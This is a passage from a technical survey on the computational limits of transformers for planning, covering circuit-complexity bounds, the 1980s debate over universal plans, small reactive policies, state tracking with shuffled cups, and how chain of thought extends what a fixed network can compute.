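So no fixed transformer of the kinds covered above can correctly decide plan existence in one pass for problems of every size, whatever weights it learns. This is the strongest form of premise 2, and it needs no unproven conjecture. Merrill and Sabharwal's *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* gives another unconditional limit of this kind, for computing the permanent of a matrix of 0s and 1s.

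### A different network for each size

The second step of the proof fails if the network may change arbitrarily with the input length, because non-uniform TC0 is not contained in L. Svete and colleagues illustrate this with the question "does program *N* halt?", written as a string of *N* ones. Each length has only one question, so the circuit for that length can have the right answer built in. Nobody has proved that non-uniform TC0 circuits cannot decide whether a plan exists for tasks that list their actions one by one.

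Even when its weights are fixed, a transformer can get extra information from the code it receives for each position. Svete and colleagues use these codes to store an entire circuit, and arbitrary codes could store answers in the same way. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore require that a program can compute the position codes in time proportional to log *n*, which they say standard choices satisfy.

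For tasks that give action templates, the separation is proven. Plan existence is then EXPSPACE-complete, and a program with exponential memory can find, for each length *n*, a yes-or-no function that no circuit with *n*^(log *n*) gates computes. Such functions exist because there are 2^(2ⁿ) functions of *n* bits and far fewer circuits of that size. Since *n*^(log *n*) eventually exceeds every polynomial, no family of polynomial-size circuits computes these functions. Polynomial-size networks that decided plan existence from templates would give such circuits, so they cannot exist, even with a different network for each input length.

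The uniform case fits a deployed language model, which uses the same weights for every input. The non-uniform case would mean training a new model for each problem size. There is a separate literature on the related question of how large a policy for a fixed set of states has to be.

### Depth that grows with the input

A transformer can also become deeper without new weights by repeating a block of its layers. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that, for any fixed *d* of at least 1, padded transformers that repeat a block about (log *n*)ᵈ times solve exactly the problems in TCᵈ, the class of problems solved by circuits with majority gates and depth of about (log *n*)ᵈ. With about log *n* repetitions, they can decide whether a path connects two nodes of a graph.

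A transformer can work out which points in a network are reachable from which others by doubling. In each round, it checks for every pair of points whether some midpoint is already known to be reachable from the first and to lead to the second, which doubles the length of the paths covered. The 13 arrangements of the three-block problem need four rounds, each checking 13³ = 2,197 combinations of start, end and midpoint. Savitch's method uses the same idea, but the transformer stores all the intermediate answers and computes them in parallel. Nobody has proved that a fixed number of layers could not do the same for every network. The method does not extend to planning in general, since a task with *n* propositions can have 2ⁿ states and would need exponentially many tokens.

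Repetition on this scale is still not enough to decide plan existence, and again the proof needs no conjecture. A program can evaluate uniform circuits of depth (log *n*)ᵈ with memory bounded by a fixed power of log *n*, and by the hierarchy theorem, that is too little memory to solve every problem in PSPACE. If the number of repetitions grows polynomially with *n*, however, the computation is only known to lie in P. Proving that it cannot decide plan existence then requires P ≠ PSPACE, as it does for a polynomially long chain of thought.

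### Composing functions

Other results limit what networks with very few layers can compute. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, show that a single transformer layer cannot compose two functions, as in finding a person's grandparent in a family tree, if their domains are large enough. They prove this using communication complexity, which studies how much information the separate parts of a computation have to exchange.

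To find a grandparent, a single layer has to look up the parent and then that person's parent. But the position that gives the answer collects information only once, and it sets its attention weights before the parent has been identified. It would therefore have to collect a summary of the whole family tree. A tree of 100,000 people takes about 1.7 million bits, while 4,096 16-bit numbers hold only 65,536 bits. A second layer solves the problem, because the first can find the parent and the second the grandparent. Peng and colleagues report that the failure occurs even in examples with quite small domains.

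Chen, Peng and Wu later proved a version for several layers. It applies to decoders, the transformers behind language models, in which each position can attend only to itself and earlier ones. For any fixed *D*, a decoder with *D* layers can compose *D* functions only if its width grows polynomially with the input length, whereas a decoder with *D* + 1 layers can do so with far less width. The proof does not depend on unproven assumptions. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that similar bounds for encoders, where every position can attend to all the others, would imply new limits on constant-depth circuits, which would be a technical breakthrough.

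Composition matters for planning because carrying out a sequence of actions composes their effects, as in tracking a ball under shuffled cups. These bounds come from the network's small number of layers and limited width, not from TC0, since a constant-depth circuit can easily compose two functions given as tables. For a network with dozens of layers, the theorem applies to chains of dozens of look-ups, and a single pass may well handle shorter ones.

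### A bound on the number of planning steps

Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, tries to turn depth and width into a maximum plan length. For a task with *s* states and *a* actions, and a transformer with *D* layers and *w* numbers per position, Guo claims that the longest plan the network can produce with a success rate of at least two thirds is at most on the order of

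*D*² · log *w* / (log *s* + log *a*).

Guo's argument compares the bits that planning requires with the bits the model can pass on. Specifying the state and action at each planning step takes log *s* + log *a* bits, and Guo assumes that a layer can pass on only about log *w* bits in sequence. The comparison covers several steps of chain of thought, so the result is not strictly a limit on one pass. Guo also gives a lower bound, with *D* in place of *D*², for tasks where the prompt lists the outcome of every action in every state.

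Guo acknowledges in the thesis that the formula predicts actual performance poorly. For Blocksworld with four blocks, which has 73 states and by Guo's count 12 actions, the formula gives a network with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 a limit of 89 steps. The observed maximum was between 1.4 and 1.8 steps. Guo attributes part of this roughly fiftyfold gap to five factors, including mismatched training data and the way the model splits text into tokens. Accounting for them lowers the limit to about 31 steps, which is still about 17 times the observed maximum. Guo concludes that the formula describes how capacity scales but does not predict a specific number of steps. The limit of 89 also depends on a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. With a constant of 1, the formula gives about 1,260 steps.

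There are also reasons to doubt the scaling. Guo calls the upper bound unconditional, but the proof is a sketch, and its limit on the number of reasoning steps comes from an earlier theorem that assumes errors in one step enlarge those in the next. For the figure of log *w* bits per layer, Guo cites Merrill and Sabharwal's TC0 bound, which sets no such limit on individual layers. Blocksworld itself looks like a counterexample if padding is allowed. If the strategy is to put all the blocks on the table and then build the goal towers, a constant-depth circuit can compute each move from the initial state, the goal and the moves so far. With suitable weights, a fixed padded transformer could therefore write correct plans for any number of blocks, one move at a time. In Guo's formula, by contrast, the maximum plan length shrinks as blocks are added, because the number of states increases.

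Experiments also suggest that something other than capacity limits current networks. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) reports on small transformers trained to plan several steps ahead without writing anything down. They solved three-step tasks for most numbers of branches, but their success rate fell to near zero as the number of steps grew. Adding layers, width or attention heads did not remove the limit, although a bound like Guo's implies that more layers should help. On the longer tasks, the networks learned a local rule of thumb but never the full multi-step method, which suggests that the obstacle lay in training.

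## Fixed policies and the debate over universal plans

Planning researchers would call a transformer that reads a situation and a goal and names the next action in a single forward pass a *policy*, a function from the current situation to the next action. To get a plan, one carries out the action and applies the policy again to the resulting situation. This differs from deciding plan existence because a policy doesn't have to determine in advance whether the goal is reachable, and it gets one pass for every action in the plan.

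The Turing machine tasks behind premise 1 show how different the two jobs are. At most one action is ever applicable in these tasks, so a trivial policy that always chooses it will reach the goal whenever the goal is reachable. Premise 1 therefore doesn't show that good policies are hard to obtain. Showing that requires tasks in which the choice of action matters, and planning researchers had been arguing about those since 1987.

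### Ginsberg's counting argument

The debate began when Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed giving a robot one *universal plan* that compactly represents every classical plan. The robot executes different parts of the plan depending on what happens in the environment. In his example, a baby wanders around a blocks world and occasionally knocks the blocks over.

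In *Universal Planning*, Ginsberg (1989) defined a universal plan as an arbitrary function from situations to primitive actions, and asked how large a circuit must be to store one. He assumed *n* yes-or-no sensors, with every combination of readings possible, and *a* actions that the circuit can switch on or off. There are then 2ⁿ situations and 2ᵃ possible responses to each, which gives (2ᵃ)^(2ⁿ) universal plans.

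There are far fewer small circuits than universal plans. A gate with two inputs can be one of 16 types. A circuit with *n* inputs, *a* outputs and *g* gates has 2*g* + *a* connections, each of which can come from any of *g* + *n* signals, so there are at most 16ᵍ · (*g* + *n*)^(2*g* + *a*) such circuits. With 20 sensors and one action, 30,000 gates allow about 2 to the power 1,012,000 circuits, compared with 2 to the power 1,048,576 universal plans. Fewer than one plan in 2 to the power 36,000 can therefore be computed by a circuit of that size.

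| Sensors | Situations | Gates needed for as many circuits as plans (one action) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | about 60 |
| 20 | 1.0 million | about 31,000 |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | about 20 million |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | about 15 billion |

Ginsberg put the required size on the order of 2ⁿ. Solving his formula gives a size proportional to 2ⁿ/*n*, which is somewhat smaller but still exponential.

He also noticed that the argument would seem to rule out ordinary planners too, since a computer running one is also a collection of gates. His only answer was an intuition that people solve planning problems by "figuring out what to do" and that machines could do the same. A better answer is that the counting argument concerns arbitrary functions, and choosing the first step of a shortest plan is not one, because a short program can compute it, if slowly. Counting can't show that such a function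 needs a large circuit.

### Structure, variables and caches

Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, made the same objection by applying the counting argument to vision. The argument doesn't depend on the inputs being sensor readings or the outputs being actions, so it would also show that vision takes computation exponential in the number of pixels. Vision is feasible because images have structure, and Chapman expected activity to be feasible for the same reason. In Blocksworld, the 110 propositions for ten blocks have about 10³³ combinations of values, but fewer than 59 million of them describe possible arrangements of blocks.

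Ginsberg had offered a Blocksworld problem as a hard case. Nine lettered blocks must spell "fruitcake", and they can start in more than 9! = 362,880 situations. Chapman wrote a program called Blockhead that copies any stack of lettered blocks, and showed it on a problem with 45 blocks and about 10⁵⁶ arrangements. Its central circuit has 152 gates and represents only the parts of the scene that it points to with a few visual markers. One marker tracks the next block to copy, another a block with the same letter, and another the top of whatever is piled on that block.

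Blockhead doesn't refute Ginsberg's claim about pure functions, though. The positions of its markers act as a memory, so Blockhead can respond differently to the same scene. It also relies heavily on its visual system, which in Chapman's version took its information directly from the program's record of the blocks. The lesson for transformers is that a little memory and well-chosen operations can replace a huge table.

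*In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) defends universal plans as stores of ready-made reactions to classes of situations, which make responses faster but take up memory. Schoppers rejected both extremes of this tradeoff and argued for using more memory. In his rejoinder, *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, Ginsberg (1989) distinguished plans that prescribe an action for every situation from plans that cover only some situations and mainly store the results of earlier planning. He had attacked only complete coverage in his original article, and he accepted that an agent could prepare for all reasonably likely contingencies.

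Five years later, Schoppers (1994), in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, dropped the assumption that every combination of readings is possible. For a domain with *w* states, he estimated an average plan size of *w*/log *w*, which is still close to the number of states. But actual universal plans for a Blocksworld with *N* blocks, which has about *N*ᴺ states, grew only as *N*³. For ten blocks, *N*³ is a thousand and *N*ᴺ is ten billion. He attributed the smaller size to variables, which let a rule refer to "the block on top of *x*" without a separate entry for each block. Variables help when many situations call for the same rule, but Schoppers's estimate does not establish which domains have this property in the worst case.

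### Small policies that cannot exist

Jonsson and Bäckström (1996), in *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, used complexity theory instead of counting. They call a policy sound if every action it selects is applicable and it reports success exactly when the goal holds. In their weakest sense, a policy is complete if applying it repeatedly reaches the goal whenever the goal is reachable. They asked whether a complete policy can be both small and fast, meaning that its size, working memory and time per action are all polynomial in the size of the task.

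Dropping either the limit on size or the limit on time makes the problem easy. If size is unlimited, a table of correct actions can be arranged as a tree that tests one proposition at a time. Finding an action then takes at most *n* tests for *n* propositions, but the table can have 2ⁿ entries. If time is unlimited, a short program can search for a shortest plan with Savitch's method, return its first action, and repeat the whole search for the next one. This takes little memory but possibly exponential time.

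The plan has to be a *shortest* one, because a policy that takes the first step of a valid plan in every state can still loop. In an example from Jonsson and Bäckström, the goal is to make *p* true, which one action can do from any state. A planner that doesn't look for shortest plans might return "remove *q*, then add *p*" when *q* is true and "add *q*, then add *p*" when *q* is false. Both plans are valid, but a policy that takes only the first step of each will switch *q* on and off forever.

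Under both limits, some planning tasks have no complete policy unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its second level. The proof uses logical formulas with *v* variables and at most 8*v*³ three-part clauses.

1. The tasks follow the earlier translation of satisfiability into planning, in a version without deletions, but the goal is to have every possible clause marked.
2. The formula appears only in the initial state, where all clauses that it doesn't contain are already marked. One set of actions and one goal therefore serve for every formula with *v* variables, and so does one policy.
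3. To test a formula, start in its initial state and follow the policy until it reports success or gives up. No action can occur twice, so this takes at most 8*v*³ + 2*v* steps, or 8,020 for ten variables.
4. If the policy is small and fast, the whole test takes polynomial time. Satisfiability would then have polynomial-size circuits, and Karp and Lipton proved in 1982 that the hierarchy collapses in that case.

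Most complexity theorists believe that the polynomial hierarchy doesn't collapse, but this is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, because the hierarchy would collapse if P = NP and might collapse even if P ≠ NP. However, the theorem holds even for very simple tasks. Their actions have at most two preconditions and no deletions, and their shortest plans are short, so the difficulty doesn't come from exponentially long plans like those for the Tower of Hanoi. Adding variables to the policy doesn't help either, because the theorem covers every way of representing it.

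Selman (1994), in *Near-Optimal Plans, Tractability, and Reactivity*, had already proved that, unless every problem in NP has polynomial-size circuits, there is a Blocksworld goal for which no small, fast policy always follows a shortest plan. Jonsson and Bäckström restate this result. The difficulty comes entirely from requiring a shortest plan. The strategy of first putting the blocks on the table may waste moves, but a policy for it needs only a few rules for any number of blocks.

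### What random choices recover

In *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström (2000) gave policies access to coin tosses and restricted the tasks to *symmetric* ones, in which any action can be undone by a single action. Blocksworld and the Tower of Hanoi are symmetric under suitable encodings. Even with this restriction, plan existence is still PSPACE-complete.

Their policy repeatedly moves to a randomly chosen neighbouring state and counts its steps. Because every move is reversible, the walk can't get trapped in states from which the goal is unreachable. The expected number of steps to the goal is at most on the order of the number of states times the number of links between them. If the walk finds the goal, a plan exists. If it gives up after enough steps, it may have missed a plan, with a small probability that can be fixed in advance.

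This policy is tiny and each call to it is fast, so randomness does recover completeness for symmetric tasks, in a probabilistic sense. However, the policy can need many calls. For the three-block problem, a bound based on the 4,096 conceivable states is about 34 billion steps, while one based on the 13 real arrangements is about a thousand. Some symmetric tasks have exponentially long shortest plans, so no method could reach the goal in a few calls.

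Jonsson and colleagues also built a planner on this policy and compared it with Graphplan, a leading deterministic planner of the time. Neither was consistently faster. Graphplan was clearly better on Blocksworld, while the random planner handled larger instances in a domain where plans are exponentially long but each state offers only two actions, one of which is right. They suggested that the share of good choices among the applicable actions matters more than plan length, but did not test this.

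### What carries over to transformers

A transformer that outputs actions directly is a small, fast policy in the sense of these theorems. Its size is its number of parameters times the bits in each, and one pass takes polynomial time. Unlike a universal plan for a single goal, it reads the available actions and the goal in its prompt, so the same weights can serve for many tasks. The theorems still apply because fixing that part of the prompt turns the network into a policy for one goal, whose size is the weights plus the fixed text. A small network therefore can't handle a goal through its prompt if no small policy exists for that goal.

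Jonsson and Bäckström's theorem therefore applies to transformers, under the same conjecture. It also covers training a separate network for each problem size, a case that the proof about uniform TC0 leaves open. No amount of computation during training can get around the theorem, because its proof allows any policy of polynomial size, even one that no algorithm could find.

Unlike a universal plan, a language model writing out a plan has the actions it has already emitted as part of its input. It usually has to work out the current state from them, which takes only constant depth, as in checking a written plan. The earlier actions also serve as a memory, so the model can respond differently when it returns to a state. It can detect that it has been switching *q* on and off, and it can count its steps as the random walk requires. A model that samples its output also has a source of randomness.

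But the lower bound still holds with this memory. In the satisfiability tasks, any sequence of applicable actions ends after at most 8*v*³ + 2*v* steps, so feeding the whole history back to the network at each step still gives a polynomial-time test of satisfiability. The same is true if the network writes polynomially many other tokens between actions. Selman had briefly studied policies with internal state, and Jonsson and Bäckström describe his results as not encouraging.

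Ginsberg's counting argument also applies to transformers, but it has little force. A network with 7 billion 16-bit parameters has at most 2 to the power 112 billion settings, too few to represent most yes-or-no policies over 37 propositions. With a trillion parameters, the same limit appears at 44 propositions. But nearly all of these policies are patternless tables that nobody wants, and the simple strategy for ten-block Blocksworld works even though the problem has 110 propositions.

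Neither argument gives the task size at which a particular network must fail. Jonsson and Bäckström's theorem applies to any system that spends polynomial time on each action, not only to transformers. The unconditional limit on one pass applies here only if the policy must recognise unsolvable tasks immediately, because its first output would then determine whether a plan exists.

### Policies for a single domain

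The lower bounds don't rule out small policies for many individual domains, so researchers have tried to learn them. In this literature, a "general" policy works for every instance of one domain, with any number of objects. This is much weaker than being a general planner. A common tool is the graph neural network, which keeps a list of numbers for each object and updates it with information from related objects. Because the update rule is the same for all objects, a network trained on small instances can run on larger ones.

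*Learning General Optimal Policies with Graph Neural Networks* (Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner, 2021) used a known link between these networks and logic to predict where they would succeed. Graph neural networks can distinguish only what C₂, a logic with counting and two variables, can express. For example, they can't tell a ring of six objects from two separate rings of three, since every object has two neighbours in both cases. In the experiments, the networks learned policies that always follow a shortest plan in domains where two variables suffice to define the distance to the goal, but not in domains that need three.

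Many domains have no general optimal policy, so *Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs* (2022) drops the requirement that plans be as short as possible. This extends the approach to more domains. The networks learn from small instances without examples of correct plans.

The two-variable limit comes from the design of graph neural networks and need not apply to transformers with padding. Merrill and Sabharwal's padding construction evaluates logical statements with any fixed number of variables, although three variables over 100 positions require a million padding tokens. If a domain's policy can be written as one fixed statement of this kind, with majority counting allowed, some padded transformer can execute it in one pass per action for any number of objects.

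## What chain of thought adds

The policies discussed so far output only actions. If a language model also writes intermediate tokens, the number of sequential computation steps grows with the length of the text. The chain-of-thought reply to the complexity arguments relies on this growth, and a puzzle with five cups shows how much difference it makes.

### Five cups and a list of swaps

Five cups stand in a row and hide the balls A, B, C, D and E. A text lists a long series of swaps by place: 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 2 and 4, and so on. The question is which ball ends up in place 1. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, use a list like this to illustrate *state tracking*, the job of working out how things stand after a series of changes. The first three swaps have these results:

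| Swap | Balls in places 1 to 5 afterwards |
|---|---|
| none | A B C D E |
| 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| 3 and 5 | C B E D A |
| 2 and 4 | C D E B A |

The order of the swaps matters. If the swap of places 3 and 5 comes before the swap of places 1 and 3, place 1 ends up with ball E instead of ball C.

Checking a written STRIPS plan is easier than following the cups. One pass can do it, because the last action to change a proposition determines whether it is true. With the cups, what the last swap puts in place 3 depends on what was in place 5 at that moment. The same difference appears in chess. Merrill and colleagues prove that following a game is as hard as following the cups if each move gives only a piece's starting and ending squares. They add that the standard notation, which also names the piece, may make the job easier.

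The puzzle is also a planning problem. One set of propositions records how many swaps have happened, and another records which ball is in which place. Each swap has 20 actions, one for each ordered pair of balls that the two places might hold, and only one of them can be applied when the swap's turn comes. A list of 1,000 swaps therefore gives 20,000 actions. The goal is that all the swaps have happened and ball C is in place 1, so a plan exists exactly when C ends up in place 1. A general planner that answers in one pass would have to track all the swaps in that pass.

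### Why one pass should fail

Part of the work can run in parallel. Each pair of neighbouring swaps combines into one rearrangement of the five places, and the results can be paired and combined again until only one rearrangement remains. For 1,000 swaps, this takes ten rounds. Only 120 rearrangements exist, so each combination is a look-up in a table with 14,400 entries. But the number of rounds grows like log *n*, while the number of layers does not grow with *n*. The class NC1 consists of the problems that circuits with two-input gates and polynomial size can solve in depth proportional to log *n*. It includes the cup puzzle and all of TC0.

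Barrington proved in 1986 that the puzzle is NC1-complete, so a constant-depth circuit for the cups would give one for every problem in NC1. His proof turns logical formulas into shuffles. A statement *p* becomes a shuffle that leaves the cups alone if *p* is false and moves all five round in a cycle if *p* is true. The shuffle for "*p* and *q*" performs the shuffle for *p*, then the shuffle for *q*, then undoes the first, then undoes the second. If either statement is false, the remaining moves cancel and every cup returns to where it started. If both are true, the cycles can be chosen so that the four steps together move all five cups round in a cycle. Each "and" makes the list four times as long, so a formula nested to depth log₂ *n* becomes a list of about *n*² shuffles. The construction fails with four cups because repeating it eventually leaves only the shuffle that changes nothing,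 and TC0 circuits can follow four cups.

One pass can therefore follow five cups only if TC0 equals NC1. Most complexity theorists believe the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. Transformers with a constant number of bits per number certainly fail, because they stay within AC0. AC0 circuits cannot follow even two cups if each step in the list either swaps them or leaves them in place, because the answer depends on whether the number of swaps is odd or even.

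Researchers have found the same difficulty in other settings. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) proves that tracking a fixed number of objects through a video is NC1-complete when there are at least five objects and the only moves are swaps between neighbours. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) uses the rearrangement puzzle as a model for state tracking in general, because every other tracking task in the same family can be translated into it.

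### Writing the arrangement down

With chain of thought, the model can write the arrangement after every swap, as in the table above. If each of the 120 arrangements has its own token, the next token depends only on the previous arrangement and the next swap. There are 10 possible swaps, so the feed-forward step can store the result for each of the 1,200 combinations. To write arrangement number *k*, the attention step has to find swap number *k* in the list. Working through a list of 1,000 swaps takes about 1,000 tokens, and the final arrangement contains the answer.

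Merrill and Sabharwal prove a more general version. A *finite automaton* is a machine that reads its input once from left to right and has a fixed number of internal states, like the machine that checked for an even number of a's. For any given automaton, there is a transformer that can imitate it by writing the automaton's state after each input symbol, using *n* + 1 tokens for an input of length *n*. The transformer needs very few layers, and *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) notes that with chain of thought, one or two layers are enough to compose rearrangements of any fixed number of objects.

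Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* by training small transformers from scratch to compose rearrangements of five objects. Without chain of thought, accuracy mostly stayed around 20 percent, the same as guessing a number from one to five. Transformers trained to write out the intermediate arrangements did well.

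A third group of networks was trained to predict the same intermediate arrangements at the matching input positions but could not read them back, to test whether the arrangements helped only by giving training more information about the task. This helped a little but left a wide gap to chain of thought, especially for networks with few layers. The third group did well at moderate lengths on adding numbers modulo 7, a task inside TC0. These results fit the explanation that reading the tokens back matters because it allows more serial computation. Whether training finds such procedures outside controlled experiments is a separate question. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) includes a puzzle with five items and a list of swaps among its tasks.

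### Tokens and Turing machine steps

An automaton has a fixed memory, but Merrill and Sabharwal's main theorem concerns Turing machines, which have a tape. Let TIME(*t*) be the problems that a Turing machine can solve in a number of steps proportional to *t*, and CoT(*t*) the problems that some fixed transformer can solve after writing a number of tokens proportional to *t*. Both *t* and the input length *n* may grow. Then

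TIME(*t*) ⊆ CoT(*t*) ⊆ TIME(*t*² + *n*²),

where the right-hand side leaves out logarithmic factors.

The left half shows that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine at a rate of one token per step. Writing out the whole tape after each step would take far too many tokens. Each token instead records only what changed: the new internal state, the symbol that the machine wrote, and the direction in which the head moved. To produce the next token, the transformer reconstructs what the machine reads now:

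1. Add up all the head movements so far, which gives the current position of the head.
2. Find the latest earlier step at which the head was in the same position.
3. Take the symbol written at that step, or the original content of the cell if there was no such step.

Suppose the machine's head starts at cell 1 and the first three tokens record "write x, move right", "write y, move right" and "write z, move left". The movements add up to +1, so the head is at cell 2. It was last there at the second step, when the machine wrote y, so it now reads y. The feed-forward step then looks up the machine's rule for y and the current state.

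Finding the matching step is difficult because attention computes averages instead of sums, so the transformer only gets the head position *h* divided by the number of tokens so far. It might hold 2/10 at token 10 and 2/40 at token 40, although the head is at cell 2 both times. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with the transformer's normalisation step, which rescales a vector to a standard length. The pairs (2/10, 1/10) and (2/40, 1/40) point in the same direction as (2, 1), so they become equal after rescaling, while pairs for any other cell point in a different direction. An attention head can then pick out the steps with the same head position.

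The right half of the theorem limits what the tokens can achieve. A Turing machine can simulate the transformer. The final text has *n* + *t* positions, and at each one the machine compares the current token with all the earlier ones, so each attention head needs at most (*n* + *t*)² comparisons. If *t* is polynomial in *n*, each comparison involves numbers with about log *n* bits and takes little time. With 1,000 input tokens and 9,000 written ones, an attention head needs at most 100 million comparisons.

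A Turing machine can solve any problem in P in polynomially many steps, so a transformer can solve it with polynomially many tokens. Conversely, *t*² + *n*² is polynomial in *n* whenever *t* is, so a Turing machine can simulate in polynomial time any transformer that writes polynomially many tokens. Transformers with polynomially long chains of thought can therefore solve exactly the problems in P.

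The left half assumes transformers that differ from those in use. Their attention splits its weight equally among the best matches, each position can attend only to earlier positions and not to itself, and each layer can choose which numbers to rescale. The right half doesn't need these assumptions. Kolaitis and Sengupta also list a 2026 theorem by Jiang and colleagues that transformers with ordinary softmax attention and logarithmic precision can simulate any Turing machine if the number of tokens is unlimited.

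A transformer with *t* tokens can do at least what a Turing machine does in *t* steps, and possibly as much as one does in about *t*² steps. Transformers do exceed the lower bound on some problems, because a single pass processes the whole input in parallel. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of checking whether *n* bits are all 1. A Turing machine needs *n* steps to read every bit, while one attention head can look for a 0 without any extra tokens.

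### One token per gate

Li and colleagues prove a version of the result for circuits. For any circuit with *T* gates, where *T* is polynomial, there is a transformer that computes it by writing about *T* tokens, one for each gate's value. The positional encoding describes the next gate, giving its type and the positions of its two inputs. Attention fetches the two values, the feed-forward step computes the gate's output, and the result becomes a token that later gates can use.

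With chain of thought, a transformer can evaluate a circuit one gate per pass, writing each gate's value as a token. For the formula "(not *x*) and *y*", with *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, it first writes 1 for "not *x*" and then 1 for the whole formula. Later passes read these tokens as input, so the fixed number of layers no longer limits the depth of the computation.

Circuits may differ arbitrarily from one input length to the next, so this version allows a different transformer for each length. With polynomially many tokens, these transformers can solve exactly the problems in P/poly, the class with polynomial-size circuits. P/poly contains all of P. It also contains some problems that no algorithm can solve, for the same reason that non-uniform TC0 does.

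Very short chains of thought add little computational power. Li and colleagues show that a transformer that writes only about log *n* tokens stays within AC0 with constant precision, and within TC0 with logarithmic precision if its numbers are fixed-point. If every token is 0 or 1, there are only *n* possible chains of log₂ *n* tokens. A circuit can check all of them in parallel, testing whether each token is the one the transformer would have written after the tokens before it. Exactly one chain passes, and the circuit outputs that chain's answer.

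The number of tokens corresponds to the size of a circuit, while the number of times a block of layers is repeated corresponds to its depth. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) compares chain of thought with methods that feed the network's internal numbers back into it instead of tokens. With a suitable network for each input length, about (log *n*)ᵏ rounds of feedback solve exactly the problems in non-uniform TCᵏ, while the same number of written tokens cannot go beyond TCᵏ⁻¹. For the list of 1,000 swaps, feedback can use the pairing method and finish in about ten rounds, while chain of thought writes one arrangement at a time and takes about a thousand tokens.

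### More tokens solve more problems

*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that no fixed polynomial budget of reasoning tokens, such as *n*², is enough for every problem in P. For any reasonable budget *r*(*n*) of at least *n* tokens and any ε > 0, some problem is solvable with *r*(*n*)¹⁺ᵋ tokens but not with a number of tokens proportional to *r*(*n*). The proof does not rely on any unproven conjecture.

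Theorems of this kind are usually proved with a program that runs other programs and gives the opposite answer, as in the proof of the space hierarchy theorem. Le and colleagues doubt that this works cleanly here, because there is no natural way for one transformer to read a description of another and run it. They instead use the known theorem that Turing machines can solve more problems in more time. A Turing machine can simulate *t* tokens in at most about *t*³ steps (a generous version of the bound above), and a transformer can simulate *t*⁹ Turing machine steps with *t*⁹ tokens, so transformers can solve more problems with *t*⁹ tokens than with *t*.

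A factor that large can't separate *n* tokens from *n*², so the second part of the proof uses padding to magnify small differences. It assumes, for contradiction, that *n* tokens are enough to solve every problem that *n*² tokens can solve.

1. Take any problem that a transformer solves with *m*³ tokens on inputs of length *m*.
2. Add filler to each input until its length is *N* = *m*^1.5. The *m*³ tokens are now only *N*² tokens, measured against the longer input.
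3. By assumption, some transformer solves the padded problem with about *N* tokens.
4. Build a transformer that receives the original input, writes the filler itself as chain of thought, and then continues like the transformer from step 3. It uses about 2*m*^1.5 tokens, which is less than *m*² for large *m*.

So *n*² tokens would be as good as *n*³. Repeating the argument shows that *n*³ would be as good as *n*⁴, and so on up to *n*⁹, which contradicts the first part of the proof. The technical work is in keeping the filler from disturbing the original transformer's attention. The argument doesn't cover chains shorter than *n* tokens. It also doesn't identify any everyday problem that needs, say, *n*² tokens rather than *n*^1.9.

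### How many tokens a particular task needs

Lower bounds on the length of a chain of thought are harder to prove for specific tasks. Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reasoning about Reasoning* why running time gives little help. If every algorithm for a problem needs *T* steps and one pass takes about *n*² steps, then a chain of thought needs at least *T*/*n*² tokens. But for specific problems in P, almost nobody has proved that more than about *n* steps are necessary, so this bound is usually less than one token.

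Amiri and colleagues avoid arguments about running time by studying transformers with unique hard attention, in which each attention head copies from a single position. They prove that for any task a finite automaton can solve, either the task is in AC0 and the transformer needs no chain of thought, or the chain must grow at least in proportion to the input length *n*. The cup puzzle is outside AC0, so in this model writing one arrangement per swap gives the shortest possible chain, up to a constant factor.

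Their proof fixes some of the input symbols so that every attention head keeps attending to them. Each token the model writes then depends on only a constant number of the remaining symbols. If the chain is much shorter than the input, fixing those few symbols as well determines the whole chain and the answer, even though most of the input is still unfixed. This is impossible for the cups, because a single unfixed swap can always change the result.

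Amiri and colleagues also trained small transformers to tell whether a string of up to 500 bits contains an odd number of 1s. The networks succeeded when they wrote the running result after every bit, or after every second or third, and failed when they wrote it less often. Chains made only of dots helped much less, even when they were far longer than the input. In the unique hard attention model, no polynomial number of dots is enough for this task. Like the padding discussed earlier, dots give a network more room for parallel work but no additional serial steps.

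These limits hold for worst-case inputs and for one simplified kind of attention. With attention that averages over many positions, some transformers can count the 1s in a single pass, so the bound for deciding whether that count is odd or even cannot apply to them unchanged. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether such models could solve any of the tasks they study with a much shorter chain that is also learnable in practice.

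Tomlinson and colleagues use a different abstraction. Wherever the input is split in two, each step can draw on only a constant-size summary of the first part and a constant number of its tokens. They prove that, under this limit, the number of reasoning tokens must grow at least in proportion to the input for three tasks: deciding whether most bits are 1, finding two numbers in a list that add up to zero with a given third number (modulo some *m*), and deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. On all three tasks, token use grew roughly linearly for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and was even higher for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Tomlinson and colleagues also prove that one task beyond the reach of a single step can need far fewer tokens. The number of tokens needed to follow a chain of pointers through a long list grows with the number of links in the chain, not with the length of the list.

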